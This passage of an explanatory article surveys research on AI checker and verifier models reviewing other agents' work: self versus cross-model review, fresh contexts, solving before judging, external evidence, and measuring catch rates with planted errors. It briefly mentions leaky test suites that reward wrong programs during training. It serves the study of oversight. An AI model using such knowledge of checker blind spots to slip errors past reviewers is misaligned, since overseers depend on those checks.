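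Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated what would happen if a decision model passed its uncertain cases to a language model. With Jev as the first judge and a cheap language model as the fallback, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible threshold for passing cases on. Passing cases on saved money on most sets of tasks, but the second judge was rarely right where the first was confidently wrong.

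### Own model, related model or unrelated model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* directly compares checking by the same model, a related model and an unrelated one. The study covers 37 openly available models and nine sets of questions, and it measures a checker by its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

For example, if 80% of an executor's answers are right and 92% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 12 percentage points.

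Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of models from an unrelated family. When unrelated models' solutions were more alike, the checker accepted more wrong answers and gained less. Training models to reason made them better at checking unrelated models but reduced their gain from checking themselves.

Reasoning models may gain little from checking their own solutions because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this explanation is right, a planner that runs on the same reasoning model as the executor would often repeat a check the executor has already done.

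The advantage of unrelated models may come partly from how the study averages its results. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking itself, while many of the unrelated models it checks are weaker and make more errors that can be caught. This limit doesn't explain why strong models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but those errors are probably on harder questions, which could make them harder to notice. The finding supports using an unrelated checker, but it is uncertain how much this helps when both models are equally strong.

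### Another model or more reviews

A developer who runs two reviews can use the same model for both or two different models. Song compared these options on the 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7% with the same number of calls.

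The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the improvement could come from GPT-5.4's ability as well as from the difference between the models. The models did have different strengths, though, with the same-model reviewer doing better on code and outside reviewers on documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside reviewer, scored no higher than a same-model review.

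More attempts by one model may add little if the system only takes the majority answer. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model made ten attempts at each of about 1,300 tasks, such as preparing reports and spreadsheets. Taking the majority answer instead of a single attempt raised the average score by 0.3 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8.

On one set of tasks in banking, law and consulting, when all ten attempts by Opus 4.8 agreed on an individual value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value, which a vote would select, was right in only 47%.

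### A separate context

A fresh context keeps the executor's reasoning from influencing the checker. It is cheap, since it needs only a new session, but the measured benefit is modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, gave the same model different amounts of information about the work it reviewed:

| Review | What the reviewer had | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| First review in the original session | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
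| Second review in the original session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |
| New session with the request | The request and the finished work | 23.8% |
| New session without the request | The finished work only | 28.6% |

The only clear difference is between a second review in the old session and a review in a new session that doesn't include the request. Asking the same agent to look again produced more false findings and no more real ones, but the two kinds of review also differed in language.

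Some designs restrict the context much further. *MACI* (Chang, 2025) proposes separate validators that share no memory with the planner and work with about 1,000 tokens each, to keep recent details from crowding out earlier requirements. In one of its examples, GPT-4o had to plan a Thanksgiving dinner so that somebody was always home while the turkey was in the oven. When a delayed flight forced a new plan, GPT-4o sent everyone out for an hour with the oven on. A validator given only the schedule and the oven rule would have little else in its context to distract it.

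But a checker with less information can also miss more. A validator with only the oven rule couldn't notice that nobody had arranged to collect a guest. A reviewer who sees the finished work but not the request can find a wrong sum, but can't tell whether the work answers the right question. Song's test barely measures this loss, because its planted errors included missing functions but had no category for work that misread the request.

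When a planner checks an executor, a sensible compromise is to show it the executor's evidence without the executor's arguments. The planner needs the user's request, the output, the queries and the sources, but not an explanation of why registered customers are the right ones to count. If it needs the executor's reasons to settle a dispute, it can ask for them after recording its own verdict.

A checker can also benefit from using separate contexts for different tasks. Zhang and colleagues used one context to investigate values that differed between attempts and another to challenge values that matched. Combining the two investigations in one context lowered the average score by 0.8 points.

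### Solving the task before judging it

A checker may pass a plausible but wrong answer because it never works out what the answer should be. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge answers by three generally weaker models on 21 tasks. All 11 judges marked answers correct too often, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points.

Models that answered a question correctly could still misjudge other answers to it. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. After controlling for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases.

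Lin and colleagues then had each judge answer the question first and gave it that answer as a reference. The correlation between a model's own accuracy and how well it judged rose by an average of about 0.35. This makes a model's own accuracy a much better guide for a developer choosing a checker. On MMLU Pro, the method also gave better judgements than ordinary step-by-step reasoning once the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. They expect that threshold to vary between tasks.

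In the revenue example, the planner would calculate 200 euros before seeing the executor's 120. It would then have an 80-euro difference to explain, instead of a tidy query to approve.

If the planner's reference is wrong because it counted registered customers and got 120, it will reject a correct answer of 200. If the executor made the same mistake, the reference will appear to confirm the executor's answer. The experiments used single questions, so it isn't clear how well the method works on tasks with many steps, where the checker might only have time to work out a few important values.

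### Evidence from outside the model

The remedies so far depend largely on what the models have learned. A test, a source document or the real result can contradict a belief that both agents share. In Anthropic's coding system, for example, the evaluator could click a button and find that it did nothing.

Some researchers argue that only such external checks are reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which concluded that language models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback. According to Song, the same study found that attempted corrections could make answers worse, and a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction based on feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually suited to it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also lists Stechly and colleagues as sceptics. The 2024 results predate today's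 models, but the underlying argument applies to newer models too, because an agent that has a false belief and consults nothing else has no new reason to change its mind.

Chang supports a similar conclusion by analogy with Gödel's theorem, which says that a consistent formal system of a certain strength cannot prove its own consistency. The analogy is weak because an agent that checks a revenue figure against a ledger isn't trying to prove that its own reasoning is consistent. And if the theorem did prevent a language model from checking such a figure, adding a second language model wouldn't help.

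VeriHarness suggests that the evidence has to come from outside the model, but the checker can still run on the same model. Its verifier has the same model and tools as the agent that did the work, and no access to the right answers or grading criteria. In the worked example, three attempts report a company's revenue for 2025. Two use a draft report and give 100 million US dollars, while the third uses the final report and gives 120 million US dollars. The verifier proceeds as follows:

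1. One agent, the resolver, investigates the disagreement. The version history shows that the final report replaced the draft, which supports 120 million.
2. Another agent, the challenger, tests what all three attempts have in common. The source gives the amount in euros, so all three attempts have the wrong currency.
3. A third agent reads both sets of findings in a fresh context, chooses the best attempt and lists the corrections it needs.
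4. The system makes the corrections and delivers the result with a record of the evidence.

A vote would have chosen 100 million dollars, and resolving the disagreement alone would have left the wrong currency.

Zhang and colleagues compared this process with simpler ones on five sets of office and programming tasks. All the methods after the first started from the same ten attempts, and the scores are averages over the five sets:

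| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| A judge reads the attempts and chooses one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| A verifier with access to the files chooses one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness chooses one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness chooses one and corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Giving the verifier access to the files produced about half of the improvement gained by choosing a better attempt, and telling it what to investigate produced the rest. The full process was still far from perfect, and it needed ten attempts and a long investigation. That may be reasonable for a financial report but excessive for a routine query.

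Shared errors remained the hardest to catch. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, using Opus 4.8 to choose among ten attempts gained 6.1 points over the average attempt when the attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 when all ten gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors that the challenger missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step. The challenger never rejected a value that all ten attempts had right.

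The verifier also improved after practicing on tasks with feedback from the grader. It wrote reusable instructions based on its failures, such as to check that the years in a growth rate match the columns in its formula. When Opus 4.8 started with no instructions, this practice raised its score by 11.0 points on new tasks from the banking, law and consulting set and by 5.7 on spreadsheets. On both sets it learned not to treat a matching recalculation as confirmation. For example, recounting the rows of the `customers` table gives 5,000 again but doesn't show that they are the right customers to count.

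External checks can also be wrong. A test suite can accept a wrong program, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies this problem in tests that developers use to reward models during training. VeriMAP's Python functions also passed wrong programs, and many of the checks in VerifierBench rejected every valid solution. A source can be out of date, like the draft report, or forged, like the documents that fooled both agents in the newspaper's shop.

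The case for external evidence is strong, but passing a test proves only what the test measures, and only if the test is sound. Often, no test exists for the part that matters most, such as which customers the user meant.

### A weaker checker or a similar one

A developer may have to choose between a strong checker that resembles the executor and a weaker one that makes different mistakes. The following illustration assumes that the checker works out its own answer and that the executor is wrong on 20% of tasks:

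| | Strong but similar | Weak but independent | Weak and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's error rate | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Tasks that both get wrong | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| How often two wrong answers match | 60% | 33% | 60% |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all tasks | 7.2% | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| Catch rate | 64% | 88% | 58% |
| Right answers flagged, as a share of all tasks | 8% | 28% | 21% |

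The weak but independent checker misses less than a third as many errors as the strong but similar one, but it wrongly flags 28 correct answers in every 100 tasks, compared with 8 for the strong one. It is the better choice if a missed error would be very serious and someone can easily resolve the disagreements. The weak and similar checker misses more errors and wrongly flags more correct answers than the strong one.

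In practice, a weak model may well resemble the third column more than the second. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both agents, and the leaderboard results show that different models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. Song's results with Gemini 2.5 Flash also don't support choosing a weak reviewer just because it runs on a different model. A more expensive judge may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch tried a higher-priced model from each of the three companies, and these also repeated most of the decision models' confident errors.

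A weak checker is more likely to succeed when checking is much easier than solving. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still confirm that a completed one follows the rules. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, checking helped more on logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A small model could therefore check the date range in a query, while a stronger one with access to the company's definitions judges whether the query counts the right customers.

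The best checker is usually both capable and different from the agent it checks. If none is available, the evidence favours giving a strong model a fresh context and better information over replacing it with a much weaker one.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

General results can't tell a developer how well a particular pair will work. A direct way to find out is to plant known errors in good outputs and count how many the checker flags:

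1. Collect outputs from the system's normal work and have someone confirm that they are right.
2. Leave some unchanged and put one error in each of the others. In the revenue example, these could be the wrong quarter, the wrong customers, a missing refund or a wrong currency.
3. Record each error and decide in advance what counts as finding it. "This report needs more detail" shouldn't count as noticing a wrong quarter.
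4. Give the outputs to the checker in random order, in the same form and with the same context as in normal use.
5. Calculate the catch rate from the altered outputs and the false alarm rate from the unaltered ones.
6. Repeat the test with another checker, or after changing one thing about the current checker, on the same outputs.

The person planting errors to test the checker should not rely only on the checker's own model to suggest them. A model is unlikely to suggest an error that it doesn't recognise as one, so the test would leave out the errors that both agents miss, which matter most. Real mistakes that the executor made on tasks with known answers are a valuable addition.

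An overall catch rate can also mislead if the test's mix of errors differs from the executor's. In Song's test, fresh reviews found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the failures to allow for the setting in which people would use the work. With equal numbers of the two, the catch rate would be 30.5%. If four out of five real errors were of the second type, it would be 20%. Developers should therefore report a catch rate for each type and weight it by how often the executor makes that type of error.

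Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a checker catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 78%, so a second checker that catches 75 isn't clearly better. Several errors in one document provide less information than the same number in separate documents, because a checker that misunderstands the document may miss them all.

Results can also change from run to run. The F1 score for fresh reviews was 37.2% in Song's first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. The first version of the paper based its statistical tests on the first run alone and claimed that fresh reviews had a clear advantage over a single review in the old session. The later analysis did not confirm that advantage.

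That later analysis also shows why developers should keep the checker's original output. In one run of the old-session reviews, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited findings and excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh session's advantage look statistically significant. In the comparison of different models, Song found 14 failed calls that the original scoring had counted as reviews with no findings. Failed calls need their own category because the checker has neither passed nor flagged the work.

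Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a checker finds 70% of the planted errors in a batch of unverified outputs, along with 35 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the batch contained about 50 real errors (35 / 0.7), and about 15 remain. If real errors are harder to find and the checker catches only 35% of them, the batch contained about 100, and about 65 remain.
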